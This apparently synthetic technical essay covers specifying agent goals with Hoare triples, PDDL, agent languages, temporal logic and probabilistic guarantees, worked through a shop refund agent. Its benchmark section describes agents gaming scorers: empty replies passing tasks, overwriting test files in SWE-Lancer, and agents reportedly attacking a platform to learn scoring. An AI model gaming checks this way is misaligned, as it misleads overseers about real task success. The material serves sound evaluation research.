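# Specifying Autonomous Agent Goals with Preconditions, Postconditions and Probabilistic Guarantees

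## Goals as conditions on the state of the environment

An autonomous agent is a program or machine that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human help. Examples include a robot that fetches parcels in a warehouse and software that handles refund requests for an online shop. Someone has to write down the agent's job before anyone can judge whether the agent does it. People do this with instructions in ordinary language, a numerical score for the agent to maximise, or a condition that the world should come to satisfy. Conditions come from program verification and classical AI planning, and they are attractive because anyone with access to the facts can test them and get a yes-or-no answer.

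A goal written with conditions has an activation condition, which specifies when the goal applies, and an outcome, which specifies what should then become true. For the refund software, the activation condition could be that a valid request is open, and the outcome could be that the request is closed and the customer has the money back. Because real agents succeed only some of the time, the goal also includes a guarantee level p, the minimum probability of success that the designer promises, and a deadline K, the maximum number of steps allowed between activation and outcome.

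### States, predicates and traces

An environment state is a full description of the relevant facts at one moment, such as the contents of a database or the position of a robot. *ToolGate* (2026), which describes a way to check language models' tool calls, represents the state as a set of named entries, each with a value and a type. A condition can only refer to facts that the state includes. For example, requiring that a customer gets a refund exactly once takes a state that lists past payments, because a field that reads "refunded: yes" looks the same after one payment as after two.

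A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a state, such as "the request is open." Activation conditions and outcomes are both predicates. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run of the agent.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes transient goals, which the agent reaches and can then set aside (charge the battery to 80%), from invariant goals, which it must respect at every moment (keep the bank balance positive). An agent usually needs both, because it could keep the balance positive by doing nothing, and if its only goal were to close requests, it might pay anybody. The refund goal is transient, and a rule against paying twice would be an invariant alongside it.

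A goal stated as a condition on the environment leaves the agent to choose how to achieve it. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced a language called GOAL because, they argued, existing agent languages offered only "goals-to-do", which are really plans, and no "goals-to-be", which describe a state to reach. A GOAL agent keeps its beliefs and its goals in two databases, and it cannot hold as a goal anything it already believes to be true. A condition on the environment is stricter because it must actually be true, whatever the agent believes. In GOAL, a refund agent that wrongly believes it has paid a customer would no longer have the goal of paying, even though the customer has not received the money.

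### Hoare triples and design by contract

The idea of putting one condition before a program and another after it is much older than today's agents. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that programmers now write as

{P} C {Q}

and call a Hoare triple. C is a program, P its precondition and Q its postcondition. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, then Q is true when C finishes.

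Hoare's worked example is division by repeated subtraction. To divide x by y, the program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y. There is no precondition. If y is 0, the program subtracts zero forever, but the triple is still correct because it covers only runs that finish. Hoare acknowledged this and wanted readers to add "provided that the program successfully terminates".

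Triples are useful because people can derive new ones from old ones. The rules of consequence let one replace P in a proved triple with a more demanding precondition, or Q with a less demanding postcondition. The rule of composition combines {P} C₁ {S} and {S} C₂ {Q} into {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}, since C₁ ends in the condition S that C₂ requires.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, used the same pair of conditions to divide responsibility between a routine and its caller, as a commercial contract does between two parties. In his example, a courier company promises delivery across Paris within four hours if the client hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs. If the parcel weighs 20 kilograms, the courier owes nothing. In Eiffel, Meyer's programming language, a routine states its precondition after the word "require" and its postcondition after "ensure". A broken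 precondition points to a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition points to a bug in the routine.

Eiffel's postconditions can also compare the state after a routine runs with the state before it. For example, a routine that adds a child to a tree node ensures that the number of children equals the old number plus one. Checking the goal "the customer has been credited once" also requires comparing two states: the payments on record now and those on record when the request came in.

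### When the program is an agent

Hoare's paper opens with the premise that one can, in principle, find out all the consequences of running a program from its text by "purely deductive reasoning". The premise fails when an agent replaces the program C, because no readable text determines the agent's choices, at least if a language model makes them. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* that, for a call to a language model, the postcondition Q "never holds by construction" and holds only where the surrounding program checks it.

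The environment also changes independently of the agent. Sifakis separates controllable actions, which the agent chooses, from uncontrollable ones, which come from outside. For example, a customer may withdraw a request, a human colleague may close it first, or a payment service may stop responding. Because of such events, the environment can end in the wrong state even if the agent chooses its actions perfectly.

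Novák and Jamroga's *Agents, Actions and Goals in Dynamic Environments* keeps the postcondition but gives it a probability. It annotates each action with its intended effect and defines the probability that action a succeeds in state s as the sum of the probabilities of all next states in which that effect holds. For a mobile robot, these probabilities are usually all 1 in a controlled indoor space, but not on snow or gravel. The paper also rightly distinguishes the success of single actions from the fulfilment of a goal. If a tool times out and the agent tries again, one action has failed, but the customer may still get the refund on time.

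Checking only the end state can miss rules the agent broke on the way there. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that handle bookings and refunds, therefore counts a run as successful only if the environment reflects the intended outcome and every tool call complied with its contract and with company policy.

The triple therefore still applies, but "will be true" becomes "will be true with probability at least p", and "when C finishes" becomes "within K steps", which also rules out an agent that works forever. The precondition changes its role too. Leaving C unrun does not violate {P} C {Q}, but an agent must start work once its activation condition becomes true. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses refunds to distinguish such a trigger from an assumption. The arrival of a refund request is a trigger, and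 the agent is at fault if it ignores the request. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. The environment must meet this assumption for the agent's guarantee to apply, so the agent is not to blame for what follows from wrong data.

Giving the probability a definite value requires a model of how states follow one another, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state, labels that mark which predicates hold in each state, and a probability P(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It illustrates the definition with a children's game in which players pick fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. An MDP represents chance, such as the roll of the die, separately from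 choice, such as which fruit to take when the die shows a basket.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses its next action. Once the policy is fixed, no open choices remain and the MDP turns into a Markov chain, in which the next state depends, with known probabilities, only on the present one. If σ(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

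P_σ(s, s′) = Σₐ σ(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

A language model can serve as the policy. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) wrote the state out as a prompt, sent it to the model and parsed the reply into an action. One of their test environments is a frozen lake, a grid on which a step goes in the intended direction with probability 0.33 and otherwise slips sideways. They fixed the random seeds so that the model always returned the same action for a given square, but the result of a run was still uncertain because of the slipping.

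Their models depended only on the current state. Many agents keep a long conversation history, and their next action may depend on all of it. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) covers this case by letting the policy depend on the whole path so far, but each state of the resulting chain is then an entire history. A small chain simplifies such an agent, and is accurate only to the extent that the history it leaves out doesn't affect what happens next.

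### Rewards and instructions

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical feedback, a goal is normally a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. The agent tries to maximise the expected total. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare this with classical planning, where a goal is typically a predicate. The reward view rests on the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising an expected sum of rewards captures everything people mean by goals and purposes.

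Taken literally, the hypothesis is too strong for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action and are the kind most practitioners use. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. For example, an agent might face two states with two actions in each, where every policy is acceptable except the one that picks the second action in both states. A Markov reward that makes all three acceptable policies equally optimal must make both actions equally good in each state, which makes the forbidden policy optimal too.

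The most important result for a requirement like "with probability at least 0.95" is in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), which shows that no single Markov reward can rank policies purely by whether they reach a threshold, as long as some policies reach it and others do not. Policies that rank equally must have equal expected total reward, so a pass-or-fail ranking needs an expected total that takes exactly two values. But an agent can randomise its choices to move gradually from a failing policy to a passing one, and the expected total then changes continuously, taking every value in between.

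Rewards can still be useful for such goals. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the outcome and 0 otherwise, its expected total reward without discounting equals the probability of the outcome, so training on this reward favors behavior that makes the outcome more likely. *Do It for HER* (2026) describes a line of work in which the reward at each step depends on whether a logical formula is satisfied. Rewards also give credit for partial progress, whereas a pass/fail threshold above 94% treats an agent that succeeds 94% of the time the same as one that succeeds 10% of the time.

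A reward tends to hide the trade-off between different failures. Suppose one agent refunds correctly in 90% of cases and never pays wrongly, while another refunds correctly in 96% and pays wrongly in the remaining 4%. If a correct refund earns one point and a wrong payment loses one, the second agent scores higher, at 0.92 to 0.90. If a wrong payment loses two points, the second agent scores lower, at 0.88 to 0.90. With conditions, the designer can require that refunds be correct in at least 95% of cases and that wrong payments occur in at most 1%, a standard neither agent meets.

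By contrast, an instruction such as "handle refund requests promptly and correctly" takes a minute to write and covers situations its author never listed, but there is no agreed test for "promptly". Nothing enforces the instruction except the model's tendency to comply. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model, and found that for 67% of the constraints placed in the prompt, the program never checks whether the model complied. They also judged that 5.3% of these places met their whole expected contract. The 5.3% figure depends on their standard, which language models drafted and human reviewers checked.

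Some approaches combine natural language with formal conditions. *FM-Agent* (2026) reasons about programs with pre- and postconditions in natural language, and passes a condition to an automatic solver only if it is precise enough to become a formula. He et al. use a language model to translate company policy into formal rules, then check the policy by hand, clause by clause, to make sure that no enforceable rule on database changes is missing. The hand check is the most laborious part, but it is hard to see how one could drop it, since a mistranslated rule is as testable as a correct one.

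### The refund agent

For example, an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests, and each request is in one of four states. The figures are illustrative.

- **R**: a valid refund request is open. This is the activation condition.
- **V**: the agent has verified the request.
- **D**: the request is closed and the right customer has been credited the price once. This is the outcome, and it is final.
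- **W**: the agent has made a wrong payment. This is final too.

Each letter stands for a predicate on the shop's full database and covers a vast number of database states that differ in other ways. A verified request is still open, but the chain separates V from R because the probabilities of the next step differ. R requires a valid request, so an invalid one never activates the goal and D needs no branch for refusals. By contrast, the cancellation procedure of He and colleagues has a postcondition with two branches, either a cancelled reservation or an unchanged one if policy forbids the cancellation.

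One step is one action by the agent together with whatever the environment does in response. With the agent's policy fixed, the request moves as follows:

| From | to R | to V | to D | to W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (request open) | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.02 |
| V (verified) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| D (correctly refunded) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| W (wrong payment) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 0.08 in the first row is the probability that a tool times out and leaves the request in the same state. The 0.02 is the probability that a payment goes wrong before any verification. The chain does not show whether the agent chose badly or another system gave it bad data, because once the policy is fixed, each transition probability combines the agent's choices with the environment's randomness.

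Once R holds, D must follow within K = 4 steps with probability at least p = 0.95. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing order and time, can express the deadline, and a probabilistic variant, PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), can express the whole requirement. This assumes that the shop's payment records are accurate, since otherwise nobody could tell D from W.

The shortest successful trace is R, V, D, which takes two steps. A single timeout gives R, R, V, D, which takes three. A request that falls back from V to R is still the same request, so the goal still applies and the step count continues. The trace R, V, R, V, D therefore succeeds on the fourth step, the last one allowed. The trace R, W fails permanently after one step. The trace R, R, V, R, V, D also fails, even though the right customer receives the right amount, because the money arrives on the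 fifth step.

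## Languages for writing activation conditions and outcomes

The refund requirement has an activation condition (R), an outcome (D) and a deadline of 4 steps. Planning researchers, agent programmers, requirements engineers and logicians have developed notations for requirements like this, but for different purposes. Some notations can express an outcome but not when it applies, and several cannot express a deadline. Expressing the guarantee level p requires adding a probabilistic logic to any of them.

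### Planning languages

STRIPS was a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described each action by a name, a precondition and its effects. The effects are a list of facts to add to the model of the world and a list of facts to delete. Any fact on neither list stays as it was, so the designer doesn't have to write down that boxes stay put when the robot moves. A goal is a formula that the planner has to make true. For example, "push a box to place b" becomes

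∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)),

which means that some object u is a box and is at b.

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) gave competing planners a shared notation for such problems. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) illustrates it with a briefcase that starts at home with a paycheck inside. The goal is to have the briefcase and a dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home. Moving the briefcase also moves its contents, so the planner has to work out that it must take the paycheck out and put the dictionary in, steps that the goal formula doesn't include.

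The refund agent's payment action and goal could look like this in PDDL:

```
(:action pay
  :parameters (?r - request)
  :precondition (and (open ?r) (verified ?r))
  :effect (and (refunded ?r) (not (open ?r))))

(:goal (refunded r1))
```

The planner looks for a sequence of actions that ends in a state satisfying the goal. The goal has no activation condition and applies because someone has started the planner, with request r1 already open in the initial state. The goal also has no deadline, and a request that arrives later needs a new planning problem.

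PDDL3, a later version, can constrain all the states a plan passes through. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, introduced operators such as "sometime-after" and "always-within", which allow a closer match to the refund goal:

```
(forall (?r - request)
  (always-within 4 (open ?r) (refunded ?r)))
```

A PDDL3 constraint can require that whenever a request is open, it is refunded in that state or in a later one at most 4 time units away. This expresses both the activation condition (the request is open) and the deadline. However, the planner fixes its actions in advance, so it needs the requests' arrival times as input. PDDL3 also does not allow temporal operators in preconditions, so if paying requires an earlier verification, the state has to include a fact such as "verified" to record it.

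A PDDL3 goal can be soft, meaning a plan may miss it but incurs a penalty. The penalty is used to rank plans and doesn't measure the goal's probability of success. Its size depends on where the designer puts "preference". In Gerevini and Long's example, every tourist should visit Paris. A plan incurs a single penalty however many tourists miss Paris if "preference" is outside the "forall", and one for each tourist who misses it if "preference" is inside. A shop that wants every missed refund to count needs to put "preference" inside.

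### Agent programming languages

An agent program keeps running and decides what to do as events arrive. In GOAL, the language with separate databases for beliefs and goals, a program is a set of rules of the form φ → do(a). If φ holds of the agent's beliefs and goals, the agent may consider action a, which also has a precondition of its own. Writing "bel" for what the agent believes and "goal" for what it wants, the refund agent needs roughly these rules:

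```
bel(open) ∧ ¬bel(refunded)  → do(adopt(refunded))
bel(open) ∧ goal(refunded)  → do(verify)
bel(verified) ∧ goal(refunded) → do(pay)
```

The first rule contains the activation condition. By default, the agent drops a goal when, and only when, it believes it has achieved it, but the programmer can add rules that drop goals for other reasons. The agent can also take up part of a goal again after achieving it. Suppose the goal is that the customer has been credited and notified, and the agent learns before sending the notice that the payment bounced. Crediting the customer then becomes a goal again. If the payment bounces after the notice has gone out, the agent has already dropped the whole goal and does nothing.

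De Boer and colleagues also give a way to prove that such a program works. The proof that condition φ leads to condition ψ has two steps. The first uses Hoare triples to show that every rule, applied where φ holds and ψ does not, leaves φ or ψ true. The second shows that at least one rule always makes ψ true. If the agent never neglects a rule forever, ψ must eventually follow. These proofs can be chained, so if "open" leads to "verified" and "verified" leads to "refunded", then "open" leads to "refunded". The worked example is a proof that a shopping agent with the goal of buying two books comes to believe that it has bought them.

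The method fails on the first step of the refund example. An attempt to verify a request in state R leads to V only 90% of the time, and 2% of the time it leads to W, where neither the starting condition nor the desired one holds. Even when such a proof succeeds, its conclusion is about the agent's beliefs, and "eventually" sets no time limit.

Jadex, a Java framework for agents, lets the programmer attach separate conditions to a goal for the different stages of its life. For the refund goal, they could be:

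- **Creation condition:** a valid request is open.
- **Context condition:** the payment service is available. While this is false, the agent suspends the goal.
- **Target condition:** the right customer has been credited.
- **Drop condition:** the customer has withdrawn the request.

Jadex evaluates these conditions on the agent's beliefs, as GOAL does. An agent can drop a goal without meeting the requirement. For example, if a programmer set the drop condition to "four steps have passed", the agent would stop working on late refunds while the shop still owed the money.

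Goal decomposition trees, the basis of the GDT4MAS design method, break an agent's main goal into subgoals until each one corresponds to a single action. *Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees* (Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini, 2008) gives each tree a precondition and a triggering context. The agent runs the tree each time the triggering context becomes true while the precondition is true. The designer can cap the number of runs by putting a counter in the triggering context.

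Each goal in the tree has a satisfaction condition, which can compare two states, as Eiffel's postconditions can. If "credits" is the number of refunds on record when the agent starts on the goal and "credits′" the number when it finishes, the refund outcome is

credits′ = credits + 1.

The comparison starts when the agent begins work, which may be some time after the request arrived. If a human colleague refunds the customer in between, the agent can issue a second refund and still satisfy the condition. To prevent this, the designer could store the number of refunds when the request arrives and compare against that.

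Actions in these trees can fail, and the designer states what will be true if they do. When a robot fails to move right, it is still in the same cell. When it fails to open a closed door, it learns that the door is locked. For a payment, the designer can write credits′ = credits if failure always means that no money has moved. But a real payment service can time out after the bank has sent the money, so the designer can only promise that the count has gone up by one or stayed the same. An agent that tries again could then pay twice.

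The trees also have an operator that repeats a subgoal until its parent goal is satisfied. To prove that the repetition ends, the designer must find a measure of progress that can improve only a finite number of times. There is no such measure if a tool may time out any number of times. Counting down a fixed number of attempts would guarantee an end, but the agent could use them all without issuing a refund.

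### The KAOS goal pattern

KAOS is a method for requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system must do before anyone builds it. Tueno, Laleau and colleagues (2017), in *The SysML/KAOS Domain Modeling Approach*, give this pattern for a goal:

[if CurrentCondition then] sooner-or-later TargetCondition

The refund goal becomes "if a valid request is open, then the right customer is eventually credited". The "if" condition is optional, but without it the outcome must follow from any state, so the shop would owe refunds even to customers who never requested one.

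KAOS then splits a goal into subgoals. All the subgoals may be necessary, any one of them may be enough, or the system may have to reach them in a fixed order, as milestones. In an example from Tueno and colleagues, a self-driving vehicle locates itself by getting a rough position from GPS or Wi-Fi, checking it with a speed sensor or an accelerometer, and computing an accurate position from the result. For a refund, verification would be a milestone before payment. The bottom level of the hierarchy consists of requirements, which the system must satisfy, and expectations about its environment, which serve as assumptions.

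"Sooner or later" sets no deadline, but a designer can add one in KAOS's formal layer, which uses temporal logic with time limits. Some extensions of KAOS attach probabilities to goals.

### The response formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for conditions on whole traces. G φ means that φ holds now and at every later step, and F φ means that φ holds now or at some later step. The KAOS pattern then becomes

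G(R → F D),

which logicians call a response formula. Because of the G, the goal applies again whenever R is true. Adding the deadline gives

G(R → F≤4 D).

If X φ means that φ holds at the next step, then F≤4 D is short for D ∨ X(D ∨ X(D ∨ X(D ∨ X D))).

Returning from V to R does not reset a request's deadline, because the formula applies to every R in the trace. The trace R, R, V, R, V, D fails because its first R has no D within four steps, although the second and third do.

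If there are several requests, one refund could count as the response to two of them, since the formula only requires some D at or after each R. The designer needs a separate R and D for every request, which PDDL3 provides with "forall". Each D must also refer to its own request. If D only meant "this customer has received a refund", a refund from last year would satisfy the requirement immediately, because F includes the present step.

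LTL normally describes infinite traces, but an agent's log is finite. A variant called LTLf applies the same formulas to finite traces, so F D means that D becomes true by the end of the trace. In LTLf, a log that stops after R, V violates both G(R → F D) and the version with a deadline, although the agent still had three steps left. One remedy is to replace X with a "weak next", which is automatically true on the last step. The short log then satisfies the deadline version, while a five-state log with R in the first state and no refund after it still fails. A monitor can do better by reporting the open request as undecided.

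PDDL3 also uses finite traces. Gerevini and Long define "sometime-after" over the states that a plan generates, so a request left open at the end counts as a failure. That makes sense for a finished plan, but less sense for a log that ends at an arbitrary point. Other formulas change meaning more drastically on finite traces. For example, G F D requires D to be true infinitely often on an infinite trace, but only in the last state on a finite one.

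The number 4 can also mean different things in different notations. In the refund chain, one step is an action together with the environment's response. For plans without explicit times, PDDL3 counts "happenings", each of which can include several simultaneous actions. In goal decomposition trees, the clock also advances when the agent evaluates a condition, so checking whether a request is still open would use a step.

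### Goals to achieve, maintain, or achieve and then maintain

The response formula describes a goal to achieve. Sifakis's transient and invariant goals correspond roughly to the achievement and maintenance goals in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022). The paper's example of a maintenance goal is that a Mars rover must always have enough charge to return to its base.

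An agent can maintain a condition m proactively, by avoiding anything that would break it, or reactively, by restoring it afterwards. The goal of proactive maintenance is G m, which fails if m is violated even once. The goal of reactive maintenance is G(¬m → F m), a response formula whose activation condition is the violation itself. Reactive maintenance might be good enough for keeping money in the refund account, but it is a poor way to avoid duplicate payments, because the agent would pay twice and then have to ask for the money back.

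Some goals combine both kinds. In Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, an assistant has to schedule a meeting and then keep the participants available until it takes place. They write this as

F(scheduled ∧ (available U occurred)),

where φ U ψ means that ψ eventually becomes true and φ holds at every step until then. A refund could need the same treatment if banks can reverse a payment for several days. If c means that the reversal period is over, the goal is G(R → F≤4 (D ∧ (D U c))). In the refund chain D is final, so the extra condition makes no difference as long as the reversal period does end. PDDL3 can't express this formula directly because its operators don't nest.

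Dastani and colleagues turn such formulas into simpler achieve and maintain goals that existing agent languages can handle. Their list includes maintenance goals that restart with every trigger, for which the agent keeps the original goal suspended and adds a new maintenance goal each time the trigger occurs. The refund agent needs a goal to achieve something after every trigger. The list has no separate entry for this kind of goal, though they don't present the list as complete.

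### Deadlines, repetition and dropping

The table compares what the notations can express directly. In a notation marked "no" under deadlines, a designer can often still express a deadline by adding a clock to the state and referring to it in a condition.

| Notation | Deadline | Repeated activation | Dropping a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIPS and PDDL (1998) | no | no | no |
| PDDL3 | yes | yes, within one plan | no |
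| GOAL | no | yes, with a rule that adopts the goal | yes |
| Jadex | no | yes | yes |
| Goal decomposition trees | no | yes | no |
| KAOS pattern | only in the formal layer | yes | no |
| LTL and LTLf | yes | yes | only as part of the outcome |

The last entry needs an example. Suppose a customer withdraws a request after the agent has verified it, and call the resulting state C. The trace R, V, C, with C repeating from then on, violates G(R → F≤4 D), although nobody has done anything wrong. The designer can allow for withdrawal by changing the outcome to D ∨ C, which gives

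G(R → F≤4 (D ∨ C)).

In GOAL or Jadex, a rule for dropping the goal would only stop the agent from working on it. The agent would still fail under the original formula, so both the specification and the agent program need the exception.

### Preconditions, activation conditions and assumptions

People often use "precondition" for three different things, and mixing them up leads to wrong verdicts about the agent.

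A **precondition** belongs to an action. The precondition for paying is that the agent has verified the request. In GOAL, attempting an action whose precondition is false takes a step but changes nothing. If the agent tries to pay while the request is still in R, the trace might be R, R, V, D, where the agent wastes its first step and finishes on the third. The goal is in force throughout. If nothing enforces the precondition, the agent could instead send money to the wrong person, which gives the trace R, W.

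An **activation condition** is part of the goal. Suppose a customer asks for a refund after the return period has ended, so the request is not valid. If N is a state without a valid request, the trace is N, N, N. This trace satisfies G(R → F≤4 D) because R never holds, whatever the agent does, even if it pays the customer. The shop needs a separate invariant to forbid that payment.

An **assumption** is about the environment, in this case that the payment records are accurate. If they contain the wrong account number, the agent may verify the request, pay on time and still produce the trace R, V, W. The customer hasn't been refunded, but the guarantee doesn't cover this case. With A for "the payment records are accurate", the formula is

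(G A) → G(R → F≤4 D).

This version is too weak. A single wrong record makes G A false for the whole trace, so the agent could ignore every other request that year and still satisfy the formula. A better specification has one formula per request, each with an assumption about only that request's records.

The availability of the payment service could go in any of these places, with different results. If it is an assumption, the agent is not at fault when an outage delays a refund. If it is a context condition in Jadex, the agent waits until the service returns and then continues. If it is the precondition of a goal decomposition tree, the agent could miss a request entirely. Mermet and colleagues start the tree when the triggering context becomes true and the precondition holds. If a request arrives during an outage, the precondition is false. When the service returns, the triggering context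 is already true, so the rule, taken literally, never starts the tree for that request.

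## When the written outcome is not the intended one

Suppose the shop writes its refund outcome as "the request is closed". An agent that immediately closes every request and pays nobody meets this outcome in one step, with probability 1. The shop could promise p = 0.95 and keep the promise without refunding anyone. Verification can't catch the mistake, because it compares the agent with the written outcome and not with what the shop wants.

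### Strengthening the refund outcome

The shop can add requirements to correct the written outcome, but each version still allows something the shop wouldn't want. Let n be the number of payments the customer has received for this request, and let a be their total amount.

| Outcome as written | An unwanted result that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| closed | The agent pays nothing. |
| closed ∧ n ≥ 1 | The agent pays twice, or pays a tenth of the price. |
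| closed ∧ n = 1 ∧ a = price | The agent pays correctly and also wipes another customer's store credit. |
| closed ∧ n = 1 ∧ a = price, and no other customer's account has changed | The agent pays correctly and emails the customer's bank details to a stranger. |

The outcome D in the refund chain is the version in the third row, so it too lets the agent damage other accounts.

A more demanding outcome holds in fewer states, so its probability can only fall or stay the same. In the refund chain, a verified request moves to D with probability 0.95 and to a wrong payment with probability 0.01. If a wrong payment also closes the request, "closed" has probability 0.96 on that step. The weaker outcome has a higher probability even though the agent's behavior is the same.

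An outcome can also be too strict. Suppose the shop counted all payments to the customer rather than only those for this request. A customer who returned two items on the same day would receive two payments, and both refunds could count as failures even though the agent acted correctly.

### What must stay the same

A frame condition is the part of an outcome that requires certain facts to stay as they were. For the refund, let balance(x) be the balance of account x when the request arrived, and balance′(x) the balance when the agent closes it. The frame condition could be:

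for every account x other than the customer's and the shop's, balance′(x) = balance(x).

STRIPS planners assume that an action changes only the facts listed for it. A real agent can change other records, so the designer has to forbid this explicitly. Program verification has a compact way to do so. In ACSL, a language for annotating C programs, an "assigns" clause lists the memory that a function may change, and everything else must stay the same. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, show a contract with the clause "assigns \nothing" for a function that only computes a number. The clause works because the verifier has a complete model of the memory involved.

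No model of an online shop and the world around it is complete, and other people change the state too. If another customer spends store credit while the agent is handling a refund, the frame condition above fails even though the agent did nothing wrong. To attribute the change correctly, the condition has to refer to the agent's own actions, which means checking the trace and not just two snapshots of the database. The trace also shows damage that the agent has undone by the end, such as emptying an account for an hour.

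Some side effects are welcome, such as when a refund adds a line to a log, raises the stock count and triggers a confirmation email. A rule that nothing else may change would forbid all of this, so the designer has to list exceptions, and the list grows with every system the shop connects. Other side effects don't appear in the database. The email with the bank details changes no account, so to prevent it the designer has to include outgoing messages in the state or give the agent no way to send them.

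### Benchmarks that score the final state

Agent benchmarks are sets of test tasks with a scoring method, and many compare the environment at the end of a run with an expected state. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 17 widely used benchmarks, wrote a checklist of good practice and applied it to ten of them, using experiments to confirm the flaws they found. In seven of the ten, a passing score did not reliably mean that the agent had done the task. They also found flawed tasks in seven of the ten, such as tasks an agent could pass without the skill being tested.

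One of the ten was τ-bench, which tests customer service for an airline and a retailer. Some of its tasks deliberately include a request that breaks the rules, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should refuse. The agent passes these tasks if the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

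The database should stay unchanged after a forbidden request, but checking only for that is too weak, because an agent that says nothing passes along with one that refuses and explains why. The designers could also require that the customer has received the correct reason, though someone would then have to judge the reason. Reporting results for forbidden requests separately would help too, since an agent that does nothing scores zero on the other requests.

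Other flaws came from how the benchmarks checked for success. In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the scorer searches the reply for a piece of database text, so an agent that recites the whole database passes. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent can overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving any tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that agents which attacked an outside platform during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

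Errors also made scores too low. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, relied on live websites. When the sites changed their layout, 13 of its 46 browser tasks broke, which understated a leading open-source agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

According to the checklist, designers of benchmarks that compare states should accept every state that a success could produce and choose a target state that trivial changes won't produce. They should also check that facts meant to stay the same have not changed, which amounts to a frame condition.

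Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause with a SLEEP command and infers the contents from the delay. The scorer only checked for a SLEEP clause in the database log, so an agent could pass by writing one anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran it. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. In another task, the agent was supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but the agent could contact the server directly over a shared network. Blocking that access lowered success rates by 10%.

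Some later designers have adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports how well its own benchmark meets it. A separate agent computes the scores on test data that the working agent can't access, and an auditing agent examines each run for attempts to game the evaluation.

### Turning intentions into postconditions

Writing a good outcome takes skill, so researchers have asked language models to do it from a description in ordinary language. They judge a postcondition by whether it is correct (it accepts everything a right program does) and strong (it rejects what wrong programs do). Researchers usually call these properties soundness and completeness, but they don't always assign the names the same way. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses "soundness" for the property that *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues,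 2026) calls "completeness".

Researchers measure a postcondition's strength by checking whether it rejects deliberately wrong results. Lahiri describes doing this without a program, by altering the correct result of an example and counting how many of the altered results the postcondition rejects. For the refund, the altered results could be no payment, two payments, a payment of a tenth of the price, and a correct payment with another customer's store credit wiped. The four written outcomes in the refund table reject 0, 1, 3 and 4 of these. The outcome that rejects all four still accepts the agent that emails the bank details, because the score covers only the altered results that were chosen.

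Many studies instead use mutants, copies of a correct program with a bug inserted. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, had GPT-5 write pre- and postconditions for 164 small Python problems. Of these contracts, 89.0% passed the test suites, and 81.1% passed a verifier that searched for a counterexample for up to 60 seconds. Of those that passed the verifier, only 39.5% rejected every mutant. When the prompt asked for postconditions alone, only 13.0% passed the verifier, mostly because nothing excluded invalid inputs. For example, the verifier reported that a correct function for finding the largest prime factor failed on the number 1, an input the function's author never meant to allow. The shop would make the same mistake if it required D without the activation condition R.

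Correct postconditions are harder to write for real software. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested models on 420 methods from 121 open-source projects. GPT-5's postconditions were correct 48% of the time, and both correct and strong enough to reject every mutant 26% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 63% and 21%. The gap between the two rates was widest when the models saw only a method's description and not its code.

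In a sample of 50 mutants that correct postconditions missed, 78% went undetected because the postcondition constrained the return value too loosely. Another 16% went undetected because it left part of an object's state unconstrained, as D does with other accounts. Many incorrect postconditions misused the notation, and in Java more than half of these mistakes confused the state before the method ran with the state afterwards. A refund outcome that compares old and new payments depends on this distinction.

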